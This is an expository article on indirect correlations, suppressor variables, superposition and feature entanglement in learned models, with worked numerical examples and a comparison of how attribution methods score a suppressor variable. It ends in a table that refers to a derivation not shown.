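# Indirect correlations in training data and feature entanglement in learned models

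## What an indirect correlation is, with a two-variable example

In machine learning, an indirect correlation is a statistical link between a property of the data and some of a model's other inputs, where the property alone gives no information about what the model predicts. A model can still learn to rely on the property because it helps interpret the inputs that do matter. Feature entanglement means that changing a trained model's representation of one property also changes its representation of another. Both are relevant when someone tries to explain, adjust or remove a single concept in a model and finds that other things change too. Indirect correlation is one of several possible causes of this, and published work often fails to distinguish them.

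A property is anything that is true or false of an example, or true to some degree, such as its topic, tone or language. An input variable is a measured part of the input, such as one pixel of an image or one column in a table. The target is what the model has to predict. A linear classifier, one of the simplest models, multiplies each input variable by a weight, adds up the products and picks one of two classes depending on whether the total exceeds a threshold.

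A neural network computes many such sums, layer after layer, with a nonlinear step in between. The intermediate numbers are called activations. If a layer has 4,000 activations, their values for any input give one point in a 4,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space specifies how much each activation changes relative to the others. Interpretability researchers often treat a model's internal representation of a property as a direction and call it a feature. Papers on explanation methods tend to use "feature" to mean an input variable, which often causes confusion.

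### Three kinds of property

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, a paper on scoring the importance of input variables, give an example that needs no machine learning to follow. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to find out whether the patient has diabetes, and the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. In their simplified model the reading is

G = 85 + 0.4·C + 40·Y + U

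where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, Y is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 for anyone else, and U is random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes. C averages 60, with a standard deviation of 25, whether or not they have it.

The glucose reading correlates with the target, but breakfast (C) does not. People with and without diabetes eat the same breakfasts in this model, so a doctor who knew only C would have to give every patient the same 15% chance of diabetes. C's correlation is indirect because C correlates with another input, the glucose reading. The last digit of the patient's file number correlates with neither the target nor the other inputs.

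Breakfast becomes relevant to diagnosing diabetes once the doctor has the reading. Suppose the reading is 130. After a light breakfast (C = 20), the formula gives an expected reading of 93 without diabetes and 133 with it, and the probability of diabetes is above 99%. After a heavy breakfast (C = 100), the expected readings are 125 and 165, and the probability is below 0.1%. Knowing the file number doesn't change either probability.

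A correlation with the target that holds in the training data but not in general is a spurious correlation. People easily mistake an indirect correlation for a spurious one, because in both cases the model relies on something that looks irrelevant. Watermarks on photographs can produce either. If most training photographs of one class carry a watermark, the watermark predicts the class, and the model may do badly on photographs that lack it. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023), a paper on explainable AI (XAI), classes this as confounding. If watermarks instead appear equally often in every class but darken the pixels beneath them, the model may use the watermark to correct for the darkening. *Feature salience* (2026) counts such a watermark as a nuisance and distinguishes it from shortcut learning, where a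 model exploits a cue that happens to predict the answer.

Sorting properties by their pairwise correlations leaves a gap, because a property that correlates with no other single property can still matter through an interaction. Suppose two switches control a staircase light, which is on when exactly one of them is up. Knowing the position of one switch doesn't help you guess whether the light is on, and the switches need not correlate with each other, but their positions together determine whether it is on. Martin and Haufe make this point with the product of two independent coin flips scored 0 or 1. Their example doesn't quite work, because a 1 on either coin raises the expected product from a quarter to a half. It does work if the coins are scored −1 and +1.

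### The example in full

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives the standard minimal example. One recording channel picks up a brain signal plus a distractor, such as the heartbeat, and a second channel picks up only the distractor. Subtracting the second channel from the first leaves the brain signal, so the best classifier gives the two channels equal and opposite weights, even though the second contains no brain signal.

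Wilming and colleagues use a version in which the two noises match only in part. The target z is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the input variables are

x₁ = z + n₁
x₂ = n₂

The noise terms n₁ and n₂ are normally distributed with mean zero and do not depend on z. In one of the paper's settings, n₁ has variance 0.8, n₂ has variance 0.5, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The paper gives a formula for the best weights, and the accuracies can be calculated from the normal distribution.

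The best way to guess z from x₁ alone is to choose +1 when x₁ is positive and −1 otherwise. When z is +1, this rule fails only if n₁ falls below −1. The standard deviation of n₁ is √0.8 ≈ 0.894, so −1 lies 1/0.894 ≈ 1.12 standard deviations below the mean. A normal variable stays above that point 86.8% of the time, which is therefore the rule's accuracy when z is +1. By symmetry, the accuracy is the same when z is −1.

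Now subtract some multiple b of x₂:

x₁ − b·x₂ = z + (n₁ − b·n₂)

Whatever b is, z comes through unchanged, so the best b is the one that leaves the least noise. The covariance of the two noise terms is their correlation times their standard deviations, 0.8 × 0.894 × 0.707 ≈ 0.506, and the variance of the remaining noise is

0.8 − 2·b·0.506 + 0.5·b²

The variance is smallest at b = 0.506/0.5 ≈ 1.01, so the best weights are in the ratio 1 to −1.01. In general, the ratio is 1 to −c·s₁/s₂, where c is the noise correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. At that value of b, the variance is 0.8 − 1.024 + 0.512 = 0.288 and the standard deviation is 0.537. The threshold now lies 1/0.537 ≈ 1.86 standard deviations from the mean, which gives an accuracy of 96.9%.

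| Rule | Noise variance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ alone | (no signal) | 50% |
| x₁ alone | 0.8 | 86.8% |
| x₁ − 1.01·x₂ | 0.288 | 96.9% |

Using x₂ reduces errors by about three quarters, even though x₂ alone predicts the target no better than chance. x₂ is a suppressor variable, meaning it is independent of the target but useful for cancelling noise in another variable.

A suppressor's weight does not measure how much information it carries about the target. In a second example, Haufe and colleagues chose the noise so that the best classifier gives the uninformative channel twice the weight of the informative one, with the same sign. That classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the informative channel alone.

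The score x₁ − 1.01·x₂ has zero correlation with x₂, because the best b is the value that removes the correlation. The cruder classifier ignores x₂, but its score, which is just x₁, correlates with x₂ at about 0.53. Yet raising x₂ by one unit while holding x₁ fixed lowers the better classifier's score by 1.01. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) cite examples like this as a reason to doubt that the phrase "using a feature" has a clear meaning.

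The gain depends on the noise correlation persisting. If the correlation dropped to zero on new data while the variances stayed the same, the old weights would leave a noise variance of 0.8 + 0.512 = 1.312 and an accuracy of about 81%, worse than x₁ alone. If the distractor disappeared from both variables, the same weights would classify perfectly. *Feature salience* makes a weaker claim, that a model that has learned to suppress unwanted variance does not necessarily lose accuracy on data without the suppressor.

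### Why independence does not survive

The independence of x₂ and z is a fact about the whole population. It fails among cases that share a value of x₁.

Among cases with x₁ = 0.5, the probability that z is +1 is 78%. The value 0.5 can come from a signal of +1 with noise of −0.5, or from a signal of −1 with noise of +1.5. x₂ helps distinguish these cases because n₂ tends to be high when n₁ is high. If x₂ is 0, a noise of +1.5 in the first variable is unlikely, and the probability that z is +1 rises to 97%. If x₂ is 0.8, the large positive noise becomes the more likely explanation, and the probability falls to 10%.

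In a causal diagram, x₁ is a collider, a variable with arrows from two separate causes. Once a collider's value is known, evidence for one cause counts against the other. The glucose reading is also a collider: if the reading is high, learning that the patient ate a heavy breakfast makes diabetes less likely. Wilming and colleagues write the condition as P(x₂ | x₁) ≠ P(x₂ | x₁, z), which means that the distribution of x₂ given x₁ changes when the target z is also known.

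A model with several inputs processes them together, so it tends to learn this dependence wherever doing so reduces training error. Checking x₂ alone against the target will always miss it.

### Where the idea comes from

Social scientists knew about this effect long before it became a concern in neural networks. *Suppressor Variables in Social Work Research* (Pandey and Elliott, 2010) traces it to Mendershausen, who wrote of "clearing variates" in 1939, and to Horst, who in 1941 separated prediction variables from suppression variables and expected suppression variables to generally take negative weights. *Graphical Views of Suppression and Multicollinearity in Multiple Linear Regression* (Friedman and Wall, 2005) restates Horst's definition of a suppressor as a variable that has no correlation with the outcome, correlates with the other predictor, and raises the variance explained.

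In 1957, Lubin extended the term "suppressor" to variables that correlate positively with the outcome but receive a negative weight. In 1974, Conger defined a variable as a suppressor for those predictors whose regression weights it increases, regardless of its own weight. Friedman and Wall later showed the varieties of suppression on graphs. *Supsim* (Nazifi and Fadishei, 2022) describes these graphs as having the correlation between the two predictors on the horizontal axis and the explained variance or a regression weight on the vertical axis, with regions that correspond to different suppression and non-suppression situations.

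Martin and Haufe point out that the definitions of "suppressor" partly contradict one another. They define a suppressor by causal structure, as any variable connected to the target by a path containing a collider, which includes variables that are informative by themselves. Only Horst's narrow definition matches indirect correlation. The wider definitions also include variables that correlate with the target, so readers have to check which definition a paper uses.

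Correlations of exactly zero are rare in real data, but some variables with near-zero correlations have large effects. Pandey and Elliott cite Walker's 2003 study of administrators' salaries at educational institutions. At private institutions, level of education had a correlation of 0.014 with salary, and adding it to the regression raised the share of variance explained from 22% to 36%. At public institutions, the correlation was about as small, but adding level of education raised the share only from 26% to 28%.

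Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues added a warning about interpretation. Neuroscientists had been reading classifier weights as maps of where in the brain a function resides, and the researchers gave the hypothetical example of a surgeon who uses such a map to decide where to cut. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, give another medical example. The baseline of a disease marker differs between the sexes, though the disease is equally common in both. A model that subtracts the baseline diagnoses more accurately, but a clinician who sees that sex influences the model may wrongly conclude that sex is related to the disease. Many attribution methods, which score how much each input variable contributed, can lead to the same mistake because they give suppressors non-zero scores.

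### What counts as the target in a language model

The same arithmetic applies when x₁ and x₂ are not raw measurements. In the neuroimaging paper by Haufe and colleagues, a channel can be any quantity derived from the data by linear or nonlinear processing, so a language model's activations qualify. The idea is difficult to apply to language models because of the target.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. Almost every property of a text is relevant to this prediction. For example, French words are more likely in a French passage, and contractions are less likely in a formal one. Both properties correlate directly with the next token, at least at some positions. Under a strict definition, then, few properties of text are indirectly correlated with what the model is trained to predict.

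In a study of steering, where a researcher adds a direction to a model's activations while it runs in order to change its behaviour, "the target" usually means the concept the researcher has chosen, such as whether a request is dangerous, rather than the next token. Formality may correlate strongly with the next token but not at all with danger. Calling a property "unrelated to the target" is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher specifies the target, which does not always happen in papers on steering.

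### Two places where a correlation can sit

One place a correlation can occur is the model's training text. If two properties co-occur there, training may give them overlapping directions, and this overlap exists before anyone analyzes the model.

The other is the far smaller dataset that an analyst uses to find a direction. Often this is a contrast set, two groups of examples with and without the concept, and the analyst subtracts the average activation on the negative examples from the average on the positive ones (the difference of means). Suppose, as a simplification, that a dangerous request adds a vector d to the activations and a formal one adds a vector f. If 80% of the dangerous examples are formal and only 20% of the harmless ones are, the difference of means is d + 0.6·f. The analyst's "danger" direction is then partly a formality direction, even if the model represents danger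 and formality completely separately. For the analyst's concept, this correlation is spurious because it holds in the contrast set but not in general. Even a careful analyst can get such a correlation by chance. If half of all texts have some property, two random groups of 50 examples will typically differ by about ten percentage points in how often they have it.

Making both groups half formal removes the 0.6·f term but doesn't change any overlap between d and f themselves, which comes from the model's training.

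A balanced contrast set can still contain an indirect correlation, in which case the direction depends on the method used to find it. In the two-variable example, the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference is (2, 0), which leaves out x₂. The weights of the best linear classifier are proportional to (1, −1.01). Adding those weights to the data as a steering direction would lower x₂ about as much as it would raise x₁, although x₂ is unrelated to the concept.

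A side effect, meaning a change in any property other than the one the researcher set out to change, may also have a cause other than a correlation in the contrast set or the training text. A layer can store more features than it has dimensions (researchers call this superposition), so the directions of unrelated properties overlap. A large push can take the activations to values that no ordinary text produces. Some side effects follow directly from the intended change. For example, a model steered into French will use more accents. So if formality shifts when a researcher steers on danger, that alone does not establish a correlation in either dataset. The researcher can easily check the contrast set by counting how often formal examples fall in each group. Usually only the developer can do the same count for the training text, because outsiders seldom have access to it.

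## How training binds co-occurring properties together

Compression is the best understood reason why co-occurring properties end up with overlapping directions. A layer with too little room for everything it has to store can let correlated properties share space. Entanglement does not require correlation, however, since in some networks training mixes a useful property with one that correlates with nothing else.

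### More properties than dimensions

A layer with m dimensions can have at most m mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a layer stores more than m features, so some of their directions must overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input after compressing it through a narrow layer.

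Suppose the input consists of d numbers, f₁ to f_d, each saying how strongly one feature is present. The network gives feature i a direction wᵢ, and the narrow layer holds the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To read feature i back, the network takes the dot product of this sum with wᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ and replaces any negative result with zero, a step known as a ReLU. The reconstruction is

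f̂ᵢ = ReLU( |wᵢ|²·fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)·fⱼ + bᵢ )

where the sum runs over every feature j other than i. The first term is the feature's own signal. The sum is interference from the other features. A feature at right angles to wᵢ adds nothing to it, and one at a smaller angle adds a positive amount.

In the standard account, interference between features is noise. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two independent features, each 0 or 1, are stored in opposite directions along a single dimension. The layer holds f₁ − f₂. A positive value means that the first feature is present, a negative value means that the second is, and the ReLU removes the negative signal that each feature produces in the other's readout. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because they cancel. If each occurs in 5% of inputs,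 both occur in 0.25%, so this kind of superposition suits rare features that seldom occur together.

The survey also gives a lower limit on overlap. For d features represented by directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the squared dot products over all ordered pairs of different features must add up to at least d(d − m)/m. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, that is 90,000 spread over about 100 million pairs, or a typical cosine of 0.03. Compression therefore forces some overlap, but that overlap can be spread thinly across many pairs, so something else has to concentrate it on particular pairs to tie their properties closely together.

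### Two words in one dimension

Training can bind correlated features together because the interference between them is mostly correct. When one feature is present, the other usually is too. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) calls this constructive interference.

Take a collection of music articles in which "Lennon" appears in 10% of passages, "McCartney" appears in 10%, and 8% contain both. Let a and b be 1 when the respective word is present and 0 otherwise, and suppose the network has one dimension for the pair. If it gives each word a weight of 1/√2, the layer holds (a + b)/√2, and multiplying by 1/√2 again gives the same reconstruction for both words:

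â = b̂ = (a + b)/2

The reconstruction is exact when both words are present or both are absent. In the 4% of passages with only one of the words, each word's reconstruction is off by a half, for a total squared error of 0.5. The average error over all passages is therefore 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02. If the network had used its one dimension for "Lennon" and always output the average for "McCartney", the average error would have been 0.09.

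Half of each correct reconstruction comes from the other word. The drawback is that when only one name occurs, the layer doesn't record which one it was. Raising the stored number enough to raise the reconstruction of "Lennon" by 1 also raises that of "McCartney" by 1. No better choice of direction can avoid this, because the layer has only one.

Elhage and colleagues trained toy models in which two features were correlated but the network had capacity for only one. The network stored the features' principal component, (a + b)/√2, which is the combination that varies most, and dropped the difference, (a − b)/√2.

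In a wider layer, the two directions can differ. If they have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6, pushing the activations by one unit along "Lennon" raises the readout of "McCartney" by 0.6. A push in another direction can raise "Lennon" by the same amount without changing "McCartney", but it must be larger and may affect other features. This assumes that the network reads each feature along the same direction in which it stores it. As Shi and colleagues point out, a separately learned readout can respond differently to the same overlap, so the angle between two stored directions does not determine how much the features will interfere in a later layer.

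### Why weight decay has the same effect

Weight decay, a common training setting, adds a penalty to the error equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. It can bind two words together even when the layer has enough dimensions to give each word its own.

In the Lennon–McCartney example, the shared component (a + b)/√2 has a variance of 0.16 and the difference has a variance of 0.02. For an autoencoder without the ReLU, the best solution keeps a fraction 1 − λ/(2κ) of a component with variance κ, and drops the component once that fraction reaches zero. The difference therefore shrinks much faster than the shared component as λ increases. With two dimensions available, the angle between the two words changes as follows.

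| Penalty λ | Cosine between the two words | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 90° |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 72° |
| 0.03 | 0.57 | 55° |
| 0.04 | 1 | 0° |

Prieto and colleagues make the general argument by counting squared weights. If a network treats interference as noise, each of the d features needs a direction of about length 1 to carry its own signal, so the squared weights add up to about d. If a few combinations of features capture most of the variation in the data, the network can instead project the input onto m of them, and the squared weights add up to only m. With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, the second sum is a tenth of the first. In the projection solution, the dot product wᵢ·wⱼ reflects how much features i and j vary together within the combinations that the network keeps, so correlated features sit at small angles to each other. When m combinations capture the data completely,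 the interference equals (1 − |wᵢ|²)·fᵢ, which is the part of the signal that the feature's own term leaves out.

This account rests on three assumptions: the network has too few dimensions to represent every feature separately or is penalized for large weights, the data have strong shared structure, and the training objective rewards recovering all the features. Real text meets the second assumption only roughly, so some harmful interference remains. A ReLU with a negative bias can suppress this interference, and the same network can also make use of the shared structure.

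### The bag-of-words experiment

To test this on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues listed which words occurred in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They left out very common words such as prepositions and kept the 10,000 most frequent of the rest. They then trained a ReLU autoencoder to reproduce about 1.6 million of these lists. Because they chose the input features themselves, they could read each word's direction straight from the weights.

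With 200 dimensions, words clustered by meaning into groups such as verbs, proper names and sports. With 800 dimensions the clustering was weaker, but it returned when the researchers added weight decay. Both results fit the argument about scarce dimensions and penalized weights.

In the weights of a network with 1,000 dimensions, the months of the year formed a circle in calendar order. This matched how often they occur together, since January shares more blocks of text with December and February than with August. No two months were at right angles, but a linear readout still explained 98% of their variance. "Christmas" lay near the months it co-occurs with. When "Christmas" was the only input word, the network returned 0.2 instead of the correct value of 1, because the rest came from words like "December".

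The Beatles are an even clearer case. The network reconstructed almost nothing when given "Beatles" or the band members' surnames alone. In real passages, it explained more than half of these words' variance, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation blocks that contained "Beatles". When similar context appeared without the word, the ReLU and negative constant reduced the false signal.

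The network placed even badly reconstructed words, those with less than 30% of their variance explained, among related words. An analyst who finds a sensible-looking direction for a rare property in a real model may therefore have found little more than the property's general topic.

In terms of the two-variable example, these correlations are mostly direct. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce its input, so "December" carries information about "Christmas", which the network also has to output. The experiment is also much simpler than language modelling. Prieto and colleagues found the same clusters and circle in a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, but they trained it to report which words had appeared so far rather than to predict the next one.

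### Links that run through other words

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, connect co-occurrence to geometry more directly. They studied word embeddings, in which each word has a single vector. For words i and j, the dot product of the vectors comes to approximate

log( Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ·Pⱼ) )

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of the two words appearing near each other and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their individual probabilities. The quantity is positive when the words co-occur more often than chance would predict. An embedding with limited dimensions keeps only the strongest patterns in the full table of these values. If co-occurrence between months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the strongest patterns are a sine and a cosine, and together they draw a circle. The predicted shapes matched embeddings trained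 on Wikipedia and the internal representations of large language models.

The researchers then removed all 144 month–month entries from the table, which has 625 million entries for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions (the analysis excluded May, which is also a verb). "Ski" co-occurs with December and "beach" with August, and together the many seasonal words carry enough information about the time of year to place each month. A handful of strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

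This comes closer to an indirect correlation. The altered table has no link between January and February, but it links both to other winter words, which is enough to place them side by side. The result suggests that attempts to fix entanglement by deleting training passages where two properties appear together may not separate them.

The same reasoning applies beyond calendars. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) derives the arrangement of musical chords from symmetries in how they co-occur in Bach's chorales, and finds that text statistics place celestial objects in roughly their true positions in the sky.

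### Entanglement without any correlation

Compression explains why related properties share space. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) identifies a different process, which binds a useful property to an irrelevant one even when the two are statistically independent and lie in completely separate directions in the input.

In this setup, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input contains core features, which point in opposite directions for the two classes, and background features, which do not depend on the label. The strength z of each feature is a separate random number between 0 and 1. The background features therefore correlate with neither the target nor the core features, which rules out both spurious and indirect correlations.

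The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the input and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its output counts as evidence for one of the two classes. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes a neuron's weights only on examples that make its output positive. Each of these examples adds a little of its input to the weights if it belongs to the neuron's class and subtracts a little if it belongs to the other class.

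For a core feature, both kinds of example push the same way, since subtracting a feature that points backwards is the same as adding it. For a background feature they push in opposite directions. Whether they cancel depends on how often the neuron is active for each class. The push on background feature j is proportional to

average of [ (+1 for own class, −1 for other class) × (1 if active, 0 if not) × zⱼ ]

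Suppose z averages 0.5 and no single feature has much effect on whether the neuron is active. The pushes are then as follows.

| Neuron active on own class / other class | Push on a core feature | Push on a background feature |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Linear neuron, always active | 0.50 | 0 |

At the start of training, a neuron with random weights is active about equally often for both classes and learns mainly core features. Those features make it respond more to one class than the other. The background features of that class are then no longer offset by those of the other class, so they accumulate in the weights alongside the core features.

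Zhang and colleagues prove each step for a sufficiently large network of this type. After enough training, a fixed share of the neurons are active on nearly all examples of one class and almost none of the other. Those neurons' weights on core and background features become comparable in size, even with weight decay. The network's error falls to nearly zero on data like its training data but stays substantial if the background features change sign. Without the ReLU, the weights on background features stay about as small as their random initial values.

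The ReLU also makes the mixture harmful. A contaminated neuron responds to the sum of core and background evidence. If negative background evidence pulls the sum below zero, the neuron outputs zero and the core evidence is lost.

In the table, the push on a background feature is proportional to the feature's average strength, so a property that varied evenly around zero would receive little or no push from this source. The theory is most relevant to properties that are usually present to some degree, such as a kind of background in photographs. Its implications are less clear for a property that is present as often as its opposite.

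The evidence from deeper networks is suggestive. When the researchers put red borders, unrelated to the label, around the images in CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small photographs), the features a deep network learned visibly differed in colour. In another experiment, new image networks learned to copy the representations of CLIP, a model that copes well with unfamiliar kinds of image. The copies did about as well as the originals on familiar data, but across several variants of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, they closed only about half of the robustness gap between ordinary networks and the originals. The copies' neurons were one-sided, as the theory predicts, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the shortfall was due to contamination. The proofs cover a two-class task and a network with a single hidden layer and fixed output weights. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that pre-training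 on diverse data keeps the irrelevant features but represents them more linearly, which would reduce the problem in large models.

### When training discards a property

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) report earlier experiments that seem to point the other way. They trained image classifiers on pictures that combined one of several shapes with a texture and a colour. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its activations to see which properties it could still recover.

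When shape, colour and texture were uncorrelated, training a network on shape made shape easier to recover than in an untrained network, and made colour and texture harder to recover. Colour and texture could still be recovered at above-chance rates, so training had not erased them.

Hermann and Lampinen also let a second property correlate with the target. This property was generally no easier to recover from the network than before training, and often harder, until it matched the target in 90% of images, when recovery improved slightly. They had expected the network to represent it better as the correlation rose. When two properties both predicted the label perfectly, colour dominated shape, and shape dominated texture. The dominated property was sometimes harder to recover than in the untrained network.

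A classifier may represent a property poorly even when the property correlates directly with the target. The experiments did not measure whether training separates relevant properties from irrelevant ones or whether entanglement fades.

### What reconciles the results

Being able to recover a property is different from being able to change it separately. In the Lennon–McCartney layer, nobody can tell from (a + b)/√2 alone which name occurred when only one did, so each name is harder to recover than if it had its own dimension. The two names are also as entangled as they could be. If the layer had two dimensions at right angles, one for each name, both would be perfectly recoverable and not entangled at all. A drop in recovery is therefore compatible with more entanglement, less, or no change, and Hermann and Lampinen did not measure the angles between properties or the effects of changing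 one.

The two studies also differ in their starting points. An untrained image network already preserves much of the information in its input. In one of the architectures Hermann and Lampinen tested, colour could be recovered perfectly from the last convolutional layer before any training. Training can reduce this colour information but still leave some of it mixed into the neurons that detect shape. Zhang and colleagues instead started from small random weights and tracked what accumulated during training.

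The type of property may also matter. If every image has exactly one of seven equally common colours, the contamination formula implies that a one-sided neuron would receive the same push towards each colour. This adds the same amount to the neuron's input for every image, so a test for differences between colours would not detect it. This extrapolates from the formula, which Zhang and colleagues proved for independent features, but it shows how both results could hold in one network.

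The most important difference is probably the training task. A shape classifier can discard colour without losing accuracy. An autoencoder's loss rises with every word it fails to reproduce, and almost any property of a text can help a language model predict the next word. Training is therefore more likely to make these models keep properties and, where capacity is limited, store them together. Results about suppression in narrow classifiers are a poor guide to what a language model will discard.

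The task also helps explain why experiments have found different geometries for correlated features. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, correlated features lay at right angles when there was room, lay side by side when there wasn't, and merged only when space ran out. With two groups of ten correlated features in ten dimensions, the features within each group stayed nearly at right angles, and most of the overlap fell between groups. In the bag-of-words experiment, correlated features clustered together instead. Prieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. Correlated features in the toy models appeared together, but their strengths varied independently, so merging two of them lost a lot of information. Related words in text share much more of their variation, so merging them loses less.

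Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested how tightly correlations fix the arrangement of features. They trained networks to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input, after compressing that evidence through a narrow layer. They varied only the correlations among the inputs, all of which bore directly on the target. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged the classes differently. When inputs came in pairs that were active together, the paired classes were at right angles and the rest of the arrangement varied. When neighbouring classes around a ring tended to be active together, nearly every network learned the same cyclic arrangement.

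The researchers also built small input changes that made one network give the wrong answer and tried them on another. These changes fooled the second network 5% of the time with independent inputs, 33% with pairs and 98% with the ring, so the success rate rose with the similarity of the arrangements. The right angles between paired classes make sense for this task because two classes whose evidence arrives together compete to be the answer, and the network has to tell them apart. The bag-of-words autoencoder is penalized less for confusing "Beatles" with "Lennon".

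In image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues found similar overlap patterns across random starts, with "cat" relatively close to "dog". Stronger weight decay also reduced the number of dimensions the classifiers effectively used. In a 384-dimensional representation, 29 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation at the lowest weight decay, compared with 6 at the highest. A wide layer can therefore act like a narrow one, so the number of dimensions in a model does not show how much pressure there is for features to share them.

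If two properties are entangled in one training run but not in another on the same data, chance is a likely explanation. If the entanglement recurs, the data or the training procedure is a more likely cause. But recurrence alone does not establish a correlation in the data, because feature contamination would also recur.

Sharing can also arise because it speeds up learning. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein et al., 2025) analysed ReLU networks trained to list an object's characteristics, some of which depended on a context given with the object. Every object appeared in every context, so object and context were uncorrelated, though both helped determine the answer. The networks behaved as if they contained modules that were each active in two of the three contexts. A module used in two contexts learns from more examples, but it also produces output that is wrong for the current context.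 Other modules learn to cancel this output, so disturbing one module upsets the balance. Adding contexts or layers strengthened the tendency to share.

An orderly geometry also does not prove that the inputs co-occurred. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict whether one American city lies north, south, east or west of another, using pairs chosen so that no two cities were correlated in the data. The network still learned a map, because coordinates are useful for this task. Distinguishing such a map from the circle of months requires checking whether the items occur together in the training data.

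None of these experiments isolates a strictly indirect correlation. The nearest comparison is the irrelevant colour in Hermann and Lampinen's pictures, which a classifier can ignore without losing accuracy. Ignoring a suppressor variable would reduce accuracy, so training favours keeping it. Researchers don't yet know how a deep network positions such a property relative to the one it corrects.

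## Reading attributions when the model uses properties unrelated to the target

A feature attribution method gives each input variable of a trained model a score meant to show how much that variable matters. Some methods produce one set of scores for the whole model, while others produce a new set for each case, usually shown as a heat map if the input is an image.

Many people use attribution scores to learn which inputs are related to the target, but most popular methods measure which inputs the model uses to compute its output. These can differ. For example, a model uses a suppressor variable even though the variable by itself carries no information about the target.

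### The suppressor's score under each method

In the two-variable example, x₁ contains the target plus noise, x₂ contains only related noise, and the best score is f = x₁ − 1.01·x₂. When x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.8, the score is −0.31, so the model predicts −1. Wilming and colleagues derived what the main attribution methods return for this kind of data, with the weights rescaled to length 1. The numbers below use the original weights, 1 and −1.01.

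The simplest attribution is the gradient, which is how much the output changes when one input rises slightly and the other stays fixed. For a linear model, the gradient is the weights, so x₂ scores −1.01. LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs around one case, recovers approximately the same weights. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one. With a baseline of zero, this gives each weight times its input, or −0.81 for x₂.

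Other methods disrupt a variable and measure how much the model's error increases. Setting the weight of x₂ to zero raises the mean squared error from 0.288 to 0.8, so x₂ scores 0.51. Permutation importance instead shuffles the variable's values among the cases. The shuffled x₂ no longer matches the noise in x₁, so subtracting it adds noise, and the error rises by 1.02.

Researchers also use deletion tests to judge other attribution methods. They consider a method faithful if deleting the inputs it ranks highest reduces the model's accuracy. Haufe and colleagues point out that a method can therefore score well by highlighting suppressors, since deleting a suppressor also reduces accuracy.

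A partial dependence plot fixes one variable and averages the model's output over all values of the other in the data. With x₂ fixed at 0.8, the average is −0.81, because x₁ averages zero. A marginal plot averages only over cases where x₂ = 0.8. In those cases x₁ averages 0.81, which cancels the contribution of x₂, so the average output is zero.

The same choice arises with Shapley values, which come from game theory. The analyst reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages over every possible order. The expected output depends on how the analyst fills in the inputs not yet revealed.

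Marginal expectations fill in the inputs not yet revealed from the data as a whole. Revealing x₂ then changes the expected score by −0.81 whether it comes first or second, so its Shapley value is −0.81. Conditional expectations fill in the missing inputs from cases that match the inputs already revealed. If x₂ comes first, the expected score stays at zero. If x₁ comes first, the expected score rises to 0.53, and revealing x₂ then lowers it to −0.31, a change of −0.84. The Shapley value of x₂ is the average of 0 and −0.84, or −0.42. It is nonzero because of the collider effect, in which x₂ becomes informative once x₁ is known.

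A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would flip the decision. Here x₁ has to rise by 0.15 and x₂ has to fall by 0.15, so the explanation changes the suppressor about as much as the informative variable.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ (suppressor) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1.01 |
| Removal (rise in squared error) | 1.22 | 0.51 |
| Permutation (rise in squared error) | 3.02 | 1.02 |
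| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.50 | −0.81 |
| Partial dependence | 0.50 | −0.81 |
| Shapley, marginal expectations | 0.50 | −0.81 |
| Shapley, conditional expectations | 0.11 | −0.42 |
| Counterfactual (change needed) | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Marginal plot | 0.53 | 0 |
| Pattern (derived below) | 1 | 0 |

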